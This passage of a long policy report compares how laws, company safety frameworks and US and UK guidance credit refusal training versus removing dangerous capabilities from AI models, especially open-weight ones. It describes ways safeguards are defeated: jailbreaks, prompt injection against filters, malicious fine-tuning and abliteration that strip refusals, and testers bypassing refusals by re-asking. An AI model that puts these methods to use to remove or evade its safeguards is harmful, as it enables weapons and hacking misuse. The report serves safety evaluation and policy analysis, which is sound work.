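The final report of California's AI policy working group, which MultiState quotes, called both transparency and independent risk assessment essential for aligning commercial incentives with public welfare, and recommended third-party audits. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. Both ask large developers to describe how they use third parties, and a developer could presumably answer that it uses them very little. MultiState expects safety advocates to press for audits.

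The sponsors, Senator Scott Wiener in California and Senator Andrew Gounardes in New York, argued for disclosure in the findings that open their bills. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) say that major developers already publish frameworks but not all of them report enough, so the state needs mandatory, standardised reporting. They add that incident reports would let the government respond if dangerous capabilities appeared. They also concede that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, and that models from smaller companies may need further legislation. New York's findings make much the same case.

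This is a reasonable defence of disclosure as a way to gather evidence, and disclosure may be a useful first step. The argument is less convincing for safeguards, because outsiders can compare refusals with filtering only if developers publish the results of attempts to defeat them, and neither law requires developers to make such attempts.

New York can partly fix this without new legislation. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could plausibly require developers to report test scores with and without refusals, or the results of tampering tests on models whose weights they plan to publish. It probably couldn't require them to filter their data, because it can only implement the act, which prescribes no safeguard. From 2028 the office must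 also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report, including any changes to the law it recommends. California gave no comparable rulemaking power to the agency that receives reports under its law.

### The threat of federal preemption

Federal law could override both statutes, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to argue that mandatory frameworks amount to compelled speech under the First Amendment, or that one state's rules in effect govern how a company runs its model worldwide. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these arguments would have to succeed in court.

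Congress has considered replacing the state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterms but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard.

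The effect of federal preemption on refusal training and capability removal would depend mostly on what replaced the state laws. A federal law that overrode them and put little in their place would end developers' duty to follow a published framework. The Senate draft would go further than either state law, because the government could judge for itself whether a model's safeguards were good enough. That would bring back the kind of judgement that SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required, and would make an open-weight model protected only by refusals much harder to justify.

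## How developers' own frameworks count refusals, removal and open release

California and New York can penalise large developers for breaking the frameworks they publish, and the EU Code lets developers write their own risk tiers. How much a refusal or a data filter counts therefore depends a good deal on the companies' own documents. OpenAI and xAI have both offered hosted models and published weights. Both test what a model can do without its safeguards and accept refusals backed by external safeguards as grounds for releasing a capable model. Neither requires capability removal. OpenAI's framework calls for tougher tests when the company plans to publish the weights, while xAI's has no such rule.

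### Frameworks that keep changing

Twelve developers have published such frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Companies revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. Its early versions paired each level of dangerous capability with a set standard of protection. Since a rewrite announced in February (Anthropic, 2026), it has had sections on a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Much of the credit for a refusal or a filter would now depend on the argument in a Risk Report. Anthropic has since let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

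GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, identifies the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without additional mitigations, so refusals shouldn't lower the level a model reaches. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the April update requires stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups for models with misuse risks. The analysis also finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

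Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sorted models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe, and it ruled out releasing a high-risk model until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. A safeguard could therefore directly lower a model's risk level. Meta also assessed risk for the planned form of release, so refusals in an open-weight model would lower the assessed risk only if Meta's evaluators assumed that people would not remove them.

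### What OpenAI and xAI require

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, contains the company's own rules for severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law and the EU Code. When OpenAI (2026) launched the newer framework, it called the older one the foundation of its approach.

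xAI has had three versions in under a year. The risk management framework that xAI (2025) issued in August 2025 set a numerical limit on forbidden answers. The revision that xAI (2025) made in December kept the limit, and the version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 dropped it.

| Framework | How the company measures capability | What refusals must achieve | Capability removal | If the weights are published |
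|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | On a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools | Withstand jailbreaks, as part of safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | An example of a possible safeguard | New assessment, with further training among the tests |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Against tiers that describe what the model can do | Help bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Not named among the mitigations | Mitigations must take the release strategy into account |
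| xAI, December 2025 | With benchmarks of hazardous knowledge and skill | Keep answers below 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, together with filters | Not named | No specific rule |
| xAI, June 2026 | With benchmarks, expert red-teaming and other evaluations | Help bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, with no figure | Not named | Mitigations must take the release strategy into account |

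OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Evaluators try to find the full capability that someone misusing the model could extract, which can include training it further if OpenAI will release the weights. Model R, which scores 70% with its refusals off, would get no credit for those refusals at this step.

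OpenAI requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. It describes three arguments that could show the safeguards meet this standard. Misusers may be unable to get the capability out of the model, for instance because it refuses and the refusals withstand jailbreaks. Monitoring may stop misusers before they do unacceptable harm. Or the company may give access only to people it trusts. Refusal training could therefore be enough on its own in principle, but only if OpenAI shows that it is robust.

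The framework doesn't specify how robust the safeguards must be. OpenAI chooses a measure and a pass mark for each one, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguard sections generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair with regard to what outsiders can check, but a fixed pass mark would have its own problems, as xAI's limit shows.

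The framework lists unlearning and data filtering in an appendix of example safeguards, and its change log says that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Removal could still earn more credit than refusals, because OpenAI would not have to prove that misuse safeguards were robust if filtering kept a model below High in thorough tests. But the company would need confidence in the low score, since under its Frontier Governance Framework it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If a model seemed to have unlearned virology but evaluators suspected that it still had the knowledge, the unlearning would bring little benefit.

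Publishing the weights of a model that OpenAI already hosts can trigger a new assessment, because the Preparedness Framework lists releasing weights as a change that can make an earlier safety report out of date. This closes a gap in the state laws, which may not require a second transparency report in that situation. But OpenAI designates the newer Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law. That document's rules on assessing and mitigating risk require only mitigations that take the release strategy into account, and don't mention further training. If OpenAI skipped the further training, California would probably have a harder time penalising it than if the Frontier Governance Framework included the commitment.

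OpenAI also says it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition would be hard to apply to an open-weight release. If both companies published models whose refusals someone could train away, OpenAI could claim stronger safeguards only if it had some that survived that training, such as data filtering.

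### A limit of one answer in twenty

xAI's limit was unusually concrete. The company built a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its rule for deploying a system was "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". It named refusal training, instructions to the model and AI filters on conversations as the means of staying below that rate.

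This rule concerned behaviour, so refusals could earn full credit. Model R, which answers 2% of harmful requests, would pass if it did as well on xAI's questions, whatever it scored with its refusals off. Model F would probably fail because, without refusal training, it would try to answer most restricted questions, including those it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. The framework didn't specify whether wrong answers counted. If they did, the limit would favour a model that refused to share dangerous knowledge over one that lacked it.

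A 5% answer rate also protects less than it seems to. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model will often refuse the same question every time, but a misuser can rephrase it. An average also doesn't show which questions the model answers, so a model that answered one restricted question in thirty would pass even if those were the most dangerous ones.

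The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied under jailbreaks, and says that a limit under jailbreaks would be on the right track but still not enough. Jailbreaks can make a large difference. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, but 20% when the testers added prompt injection, which is text meant to trick the system. These figures don't give the answer rate of the whole system, which is what the limit covered, because the model behind the filter may refuse some of the requests that get through.

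xAI set no limit for hacking. In 2025 it wrote that it "currently relies on our basic refusal policy" to prevent misuse. It considered this enough because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks. By June 2026 xAI had concluded that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed moderation filters, monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks alongside refusals.

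The closest either 2025 version came to crediting a missing capability was on nuclear weapons. xAI was reasonably confident that its models had not been trained on sensitive, non-public nuclear information, because governments keep it secret. It also relied on controls over nuclear materials. Government secrecy is a form of data filtering that has no equivalent in biology, where much of the hazardous material is published science.

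The limit had some legal force while it lasted, because xAI presented the December version as its framework under California's law. For the first half of 2026, a large developer with this framework could have faced a penalty for deploying a system that answered too often. xAI had twice promised to add more thresholds, but it dropped the limit in the June version. California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and xAI gave no reason for this one in the June text itself.

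The June version is stricter in one respect. Both 2025 versions said the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. The June version drops that passage, and xAI now commits to proceeding only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. This wording follows the EU Code closely. The framework also refers to risk tiers but doesn't define them, so an outsider can't tell what result would stop a release.

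### xAI's published weights

The limit applied to "system deployment", and none of the three versions has a rule for published weights. The limit would be difficult to apply to published weights because two of the three safeguards xAI lists, the filters and the instructions to the model, operate outside the weights, and users can reverse the third, refusal training.

xAI published the weights of an older model in the same month as its first numerical limit. As Jiang reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, Musk called the model, Grok 2.5, the company's best of the previous year and promised that Grok 3 would follow within six months. The download page for xAI's *Grok 2* explains how to run the model and under what licence, but gives no refusal rates or results from capability tests. The European Open Source AI Index likewise found only usage information there.

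The model dates from 2024, so it was probably much less dangerous than the models xAI was hosting by then. A short statement saying so, with test scores, would have shown that the company had considered the risk. Grok 3 would be a harder case. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported in February that Musk had repeated his promise to open-source it. The June framework would require xAI to consider how a covered model is released when choosing mitigations, but not to test whether refusals survive further training.

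### How OpenAI tested its open-weight models

OpenAI faced the same question in August 2025, when it published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has about 117 billion weights, roughly 17 times as many as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Before release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

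They first used further training to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none of them. Its general ability held up. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it with coding tools on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

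The researchers compared the altered open-weight model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both areas, and with open-weight models that people could already download. The altered model did worse than o3 overall. It was slightly ahead of the existing open-weight models in biology, but on most tests at least one of them came close to it. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach High even after this training, and OpenAI published the weights.

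Refusal training earned no credit at the threshold under this procedure, because OpenAI removed the refusals before measuring anything. The data filter could earn credit only for whatever effect remained after the retraining and web access. OpenAI's biology test resembled the combined attack that defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. OpenAI didn't release results for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The model may have stayed below High mainly because it was less capable overall.

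OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR and SecureBio, to review the method before the release. It adopted some of their recommendations and rejected others. The attack was probably stronger than most misusers could manage, because OpenAI used its own training methods and computing power. Its results are good evidence of what a small group could have done with the model at the time.

Testing before release is weaker evidence about later misuse, because better tools or training methods could draw more capability out of the same weights. The Preparedness Framework treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what might emerge. A company can retest a hosted model and add safeguards after release, but with an open-weight model it has to allow for future improvements before release.

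The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High, and that judgement concerned help for novices with known threats. A model below the threshold could still be useful to a trained biologist. The comparison with existing open-weight models shows that one release adds little to what is already available, but successive developers could each make the same argument while the best downloadable model gradually became more dangerous.

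If the altered model had reached High, OpenAI would have had little basis for publishing it. Its three arguments about misusers rely on robust refusals, monitoring and control over access, so none of them would hold once the weights were released. The company could have tried to remove more of the capability and tested again, or kept the model on its own servers. Its framework therefore gives removal an important role in open release but does not require it.

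### What the 2026 model cards report

Developers publish test results for each major model in a model card or system card. xAI's cards report capability separately from refusals. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives scores from before the company applied its safeguards. The model answered 54% of questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work with viruses, against a human baseline of 22%. It scored 91% on WMDP-Bio, against a human baseline of 61%. The company noted that these baselines probably understate what experts can do in their own specialities.

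xAI gave refusal training as an example of the safeguards that made this model fit for release. In ordinary chat, the model complied with almost no harmful requests, and with only 1% to 2% when users tried jailbreaks. When the testers gave it malicious tasks to carry out as an agent, it complied with 30%. The two versions of Grok 4.1 had complied with 14% and 4% on the same kind of test. The 1-in-20 limit was still in force in April, but the card doesn't report the figure that the limit was about. It states only that the input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge.

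xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared in August, after the limit had gone. Its results depend heavily on the kind of request. The last row of the table comes from a separate announcement by xAI about the same model.

| Test of Grok 4.6 | Share the model did not refuse |
|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.04% |
| Harmful requests in ordinary chat | 0.93% |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 3.9% |
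| Harmful or dual-use hacking requests | 6.9% |
| Most sensitive dual-use biology questions | 9.3% |
| Red-team tasks in a biology benchmark | 40.8% |

These tests measure different things. Some of the biology questions have legitimate uses, and a model that doesn't refuse a task may still fail to complete it. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 caught every dangerous request in the company's own biology and chemistry suites, and that no other model tested on the biology benchmark both refused more than half of the red-team tasks and completed more than half of the routine ones. Still, the range shows how much a numerical limit depends on who writes the questions, since this model would meet a 5% limit on some of the lists and exceed it on others.

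The card also reports that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dual-use knowledge, although the June framework contains no figures for these thresholds. With its safeguards off, the model scored 90% on WMDP-Bio and 67% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three times the human baseline given in the Grok 4.20 card. xAI may have internal thresholds, but readers can't check the claim against the published framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranks safety practices in general, had already lowered xAI from fourth place to seventh in July.

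xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and they corroborated its findings on hacking. With the safeguards off, the model reproduced 79.7% of the known software flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym, close to the best hosted models. With the safeguards on, it complied with fewer harmful or dual-use hacking requests than the four other models xAI tested. This is the kind of comparison that a regulator would need in order to see how much of a hosted model's safety depends on its safeguards. It would say little about the risk of publishing the weights, for which the unrestricted result is the better guide.

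In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's response included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent, including during training. It also increased testing of its safeguards for an eventual release. Refusals can't deal with all the risks at this level, because the model could cause harm inside the company or be stolen before any customer uses it.

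The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its strengthened controls. It could argue that specifying those controls met the requirement, or that the requirement didn't apply because it had not confirmed Critical capability. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which reading it adopted, and the framework leaves the decision to the company's leadership, with oversight from a board committee.

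## What US and UK government guidance recommends

Company frameworks leave the final judgement about a safeguard to the company that built it. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom have published voluntary guidance that outsiders could use to check those judgements, and in 2026 both institutes tested open-weight models themselves. The US guidance lists data filtering and refusal training together without preferring either, and advises developers to rely on a safeguard only if they have evidence that it works. For open-weight models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) favours careful selection of the training data over defences that developers add later.

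### A US draft without a final version

NIST released the second draft of its misuse guidance, AI 800-1, on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the new version added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking, and made the advice more useful to developers of open models. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

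NIST doesn't appear to have finalised or replaced the draft. In March 2026 NIST still listed it as a current draft, and at least two later papers in the same series cover other topics, such as the statistics of model evaluation. The draft took its definition of a dangerous model from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out.

The institute that wrote the AI 800-1 draft has changed its name twice. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in July 2026 and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks still include developing guidelines and best practices, but also testing commercial systems under voluntary agreements and assessing foreign ones. NIST has neither adopted AI 800-1 nor clearly withdrawn it. California and New York require large developers to describe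 how they use national standards, and an unfinished draft is a weak candidate for one.

### Which models the draft covers

NIST defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Examples of these tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Models meet the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against dangerous use.

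Refusal training therefore can't take a model out of the draft's scope. Data filtering might, since a model that lacks a capability doesn't perform well at the dangerous task. Whether it does depends on what counts as easy modification, which NIST doesn't define. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that retraining a filtered model is hard, but Glarou and Jaggi's suggest it is easy. Connecting a model to a search tool may also count as modification, and it takes less work than any retraining.

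A model falls within the definition if it has even one dangerous ability, so a model that is strong at hacking would still be covered however thoroughly its developer had filtered out biology data.

### Evidence before reliance

The draft recommends that developers start before training by looking at similar models already in use, forecasting what the new model will be able to do, describing who might misuse it and how, and planning safeguards to match. Starting early matters more for filtering training data than for refusals, which a developer can add to a finished model.

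Evaluators should then elicit the best performance they can from the model. If a misuser could put in more effort than the evaluators did, they should allow for that when they interpret the results. The safeguards are tested separately. NIST recommends giving a red team, a group that plays the attacker, a clear goal and at least as much information about the model as a real attacker would have. If the team has less time or skill than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier.

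Practice 4.2 also suggests that the red team consider every level of access, from a limited programming interface to the model's code and weights, and find the lowest level at which it succeeds. This is probably the draft's most useful test for comparing refusals with removal. If the team can't get past refusals and filters when using the interface but succeeds with the weights, the safeguards deserve credit only while the weights stay private. If it also fails with the weights, the developer has evidence that could support open release.

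A related recommendation is that developers should build a model that relies on confidentiality only when they have sufficiently reduced the risk that outsiders will steal it. If they learn that this risk has grown, they should adjust or halt further development until they have it under control. This recommendation applies to hosted models whose safety depends on refusals.

In Practice 5.1, NIST recommends that developers gather evidence that safeguards work before relying on them to prevent misuse. The evidence can come from red-teaming or from how well similar safeguards have worked on other models. The developer then estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model, change the plan or wait. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, with a larger one for severe or uncertain risks, because attackers keep learning after release.

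These practices don't specify how much evidence is enough. The developer documents that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance, and it may use other practices if it can explain why they work at least as well. Two careful companies could therefore follow the draft, get identical red-team results and make opposite decisions about release.

### Four methods in one row

Appendix B of the draft has a table of example mitigations, including a row on improving a model's training that lists data filtering, refusal training, training that makes safeguards harder to remove, and unlearning. NIST doesn't rank them, but warns that mitigations vary widely in effectiveness and that some have drawbacks for transparency, researchers or users' privacy. The unlearning techniques include "zero-shot learning", which normally means doing a task without having seen examples of it. This is presumably a mistake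 for "zero-shot unlearning".

Other rows distinguish between forms of release. Developers should consider hosting a model before publishing its weights. If the weights are already available, developers can work with the websites that distribute models to deal with versions made for misuse. For instance, a website could take down a copy that someone had trained not to refuse, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

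The appendix on chemical and biological risk is where a ranking would be most likely, and it has none. NIST treats filtering and refusal training as a single approach that may reduce some risks while preserving beneficial abilities, and then gives three limitations:

- A model may work out some of the missing biology from what it learned in related fields.
- Someone who steals the weights could train the model on the excluded data.
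- Legitimate researchers may lose abilities they need.

The first two are weaknesses of filtering. The passage doesn't mention that the same thief could remove the refusals with far less effort. A developer who read only this passage could conclude that filtering is more fragile than refusal training, but the experiments suggest the opposite. Most of those experiments came out after January 2025, so the drafters couldn't have used them.

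The same appendix sorts biological and chemical abilities by how useful they are to honest people:

| Category | Example | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|
| Predominantly harmful | Spreading a dangerous agent, or evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | Highly restricted access and continuous monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Troubleshooting laboratory work | Checks on the user's institution, with closer monitoring |
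| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing scientific literature | Basic identity checks and monitoring |

All of these protections need a provider that controls access to the model. An open-weight developer can fully use only two of the four approaches that NIST singles out for chemical and biological risk: better training, and cooperation with others, such as DNA suppliers that screen orders. The categories also suggest, though the guidance doesn't state this, that removal would do the least harm for capabilities such as helping to spread a pathogen, which few legitimate users would miss.

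NIST's appendix on hacking doesn't list data filtering as a measure, which fits the evidence that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. NIST is cautious about refusals because a criminal can present a phishing email as a business message, pose as a programmer who wants to fix a flaw, or ask for pieces of code that become harmful only in combination. It concludes that developers may be unable to block all such requests without also blocking honest ones, and should combine refusals with other measures, such as watching accounts for patterns over time and giving defenders a model before everyone else.

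The appendix also includes arithmetic that could be used to estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk. If a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can carry out 25% more attacks in the same period, so the model increases the existing risk by a quarter. On the same reasoning, a safeguard that kept half of attackers from using the model would halve that increase. NIST cautions that real effects are unlikely to be this regular, because each new target may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

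### How the UK guidance argues for a hosted model

UK AISI's work on safeguards addresses how to get from test results to a decision, a step the US draft leaves open. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives developers five principles that form a step-by-step plan for assessing safeguards, and a template to fill in. The institute then worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on an example safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular setting.

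UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer first has red teams estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Testing everything at once is often impractical, so the teams test the parts separately and combine the results. The developer then enters this estimate, results from tests of the assistant's dangerous abilities, and an analysis of likely attackers into an "uplift model", which estimates how much misuse the safeguards would deter. After release, the developer keeps evaluating the safeguards, for instance by paying people who report jailbreaks, and strengthens them or changes the release if the risk becomes unacceptable.

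A hypothetical example shows how refusals earn credit under this guidance. Suppose that 50 people a year would try to use the assistant for a biological attack, and that getting past its safeguards takes 30 hours of skilled work. If the developer has reason to think that four in five would give up before succeeding, ten remain. A classifier that raised the time needed to 60 hours might reduce that number to five.

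Publishing the weights would invalidate most of this calculation, because one of the 50 could remove the refusals and share the altered copy with the rest. A safety case built on refusals can therefore support a hosted assistant but not an open-weight one with the same dangerous abilities.

UK AISI presents its example as one of several possible arguments. Another is an inability argument, in which the developer uses capability tests and threat analysis to show that the risk would be acceptable even without mitigations. A developer that successfully removes a capability can make this simpler argument, which doesn't depend on how long a jailbreak takes or on constant upkeep after release.

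Sharing also weakens this argument when the weights are public, because one well-equipped group could train the missing knowledge back into a filtered model and pass the result to people who could not have done it themselves. An inability argument for open release therefore has to hold against the most capable group likely to tamper with the model and publish the result, even if the typical misuser is an amateur.

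### Advice on open weights

The UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post on open release divides the available techniques into three groups. The first builds protection into the model itself. The second adds external safeguards to the download, such as a content filter. The third is procedural, and includes releasing a model in stages and withholding the weights.

The institute considers training data curation, which reduces the risk, and full-access audits, which measure it, among the most important techniques. In a full-access audit, the auditors get the weights and can change them, because questioning an unaltered model reveals little about what it could do after tampering. The institute calls testing a model's worst-case abilities after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open release. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, in the same month, came close to this kind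 of test.

Researchers have developed fine-tuning methods, applied after pretraining, that are meant to make a model resist tampering. According to the UK AI Security Institute, attackers can undo the current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. The institute regards developing better ones as a major research goal, so its assessment might change. NIST's draft lists tamper-resistance methods in the same row as data filtering.

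The institute still sees some use in content filters that come with a downloadable model. Anyone can switch them off, but they protect against accidents and unskilled misuse, and companies can build them into their products. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can stop offering the download and release a safer replacement, so that fewer people keep using the old one.

The institute presents its preference for data curation as the judgement of its technical researchers, which future research could change. The preference rests partly on experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, to which the institute's own staff contributed, and on a smaller study by Anthropic. Glarou and Jaggi's much less favourable result came more than a year later. The institute also acknowledges that filtering costs money, makes errors and can lower the quality of the training data. The case for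 audits is firmer, since an audit can show whether a particular filter worked even if researchers disagree about filters in general.

### Open-weight models the institutes tested in 2026

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February.

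CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in two ways. It sent the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first as they were and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them in both conditions. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, where the model works step by step to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code engine into a working attack. The tasks include no stated criminal purpose, and the model never refused. A developer that published only the first result would report accurately on refusals but mislead readers about how hard the model was to misuse.

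GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and gave more detail. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result shows how willing the model is to answer, not how much it knows. A model trained on filtered data could do badly on this test by giving long, wrong answers, while a knowledgeable model that refused would do well.

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running it can remove the refusals. They could do this through abliteration, for example, which finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI didn't test any version with its refusals removed. In the capability tests, it switched off the external safeguards of the American models but left every model's refusal training active. This probably made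 little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking scores, given how readily it attempted such tasks. But leaving refusal training active would underestimate the capabilities of a model that refused often, which is why NIST's draft suggests also testing models without their safeguards.

Refusals were even less of an obstacle in British tests from the same period. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past this by asking again a few times. The institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Its testers made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the real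 gap may be smaller.

They can also be cheap to run. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The two governments jointly tested a third model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Moonshot had offered as a hosted model since 16 July 2026 and planned to release as open weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, and the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The institutes concluded that, once directed and given initial access to a network, it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by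 itself.

Staged release is meant to allow such testing, and in this case outsiders produced results while the weights were still private. But they had only a small set of tests, and the assessment came out four days before the planned publication. It contains no opinion on whether Moonshot should go ahead. Neither government's guidance specifies a result that should stop a release.

### Models R and F under the guidance

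Suppose Models R and F each have tens of billions of weights, and their developer keeps its danger line at 50% on the hazardous biology test.

| | Model R (refusal training) | Model F (filtered data) |
|---|---|---|
| Within the US draft's scope | Yes, since safeguards don't affect the definition | Probably, since supplying documents raises it to 60% |
| US draft, hosted | Refusals count as far as red-teaming supports them and the weights are secure | Filter counts, and the provider should control documents and search tools |
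| US draft, weights published | Refusals count for almost nothing | Filter counts for whatever survives tampering |
| UK guidance, hosted | Safety case based on the effort needed to get past the safeguards | Inability argument, which the 60% weakens |
| UK guidance, weights published | No workable safety case based on refusals | Inability argument, tested in a full-access audit |

For Model R, the US and UK guidance supports much the same conclusion as the EU Code, that refusals can help to justify a hosted release but not publishing the weights.

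Model F's hosted score of 60% is harder to interpret. NIST's biology appendix suggests testing models with systems that retrieve reference material, so that score belongs in the assessment. The draft also suggests comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. If Model F adds little for people who already have the documents, the UK's inability argument still holds. If it adds a lot, the developer also needs safeguards and must again estimate how much effort an attacker would need to get past them.

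Before publishing Model F's weights, the developer would give them to auditors, who would retrain the model on hazardous biology and also give it the documents. Based on O'Brien and colleagues' results, the model would probably then score more than 60%. The developer's case would depend on the same comparison with unaided people, now using the retrained model. If that comparison didn't support the case, the one further option in the UK post is to keep the weights private.

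Marginal risk can change both results. Suppose another company has already published a model that scores 70% on the test without any refusals. Under the US draft, Model R's developer could argue that publishing its own weights adds almost no risk, whether or not the refusals work. Model F's filter would also lose its value, because a misuser would download the other model instead.

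## Whether rules should give removal more credit than refusal

The US draft allows marginal risk to cancel the credit for both refusals and filtering. NIST took comments on a first version in 2024 and on the second in early 2025. Many commenters argued about marginal risk or how much evidence a developer should need, but few directly compared refusal training with capability removal. The comments, together with proposals from 2025 and 2026, support three different answers. Rules could credit any method that demonstrably works, let the credit depend on how the developer releases the model, or put no extra burden on open-weight models until someone shows that these models increase the risk.

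### Crediting results, whatever the method

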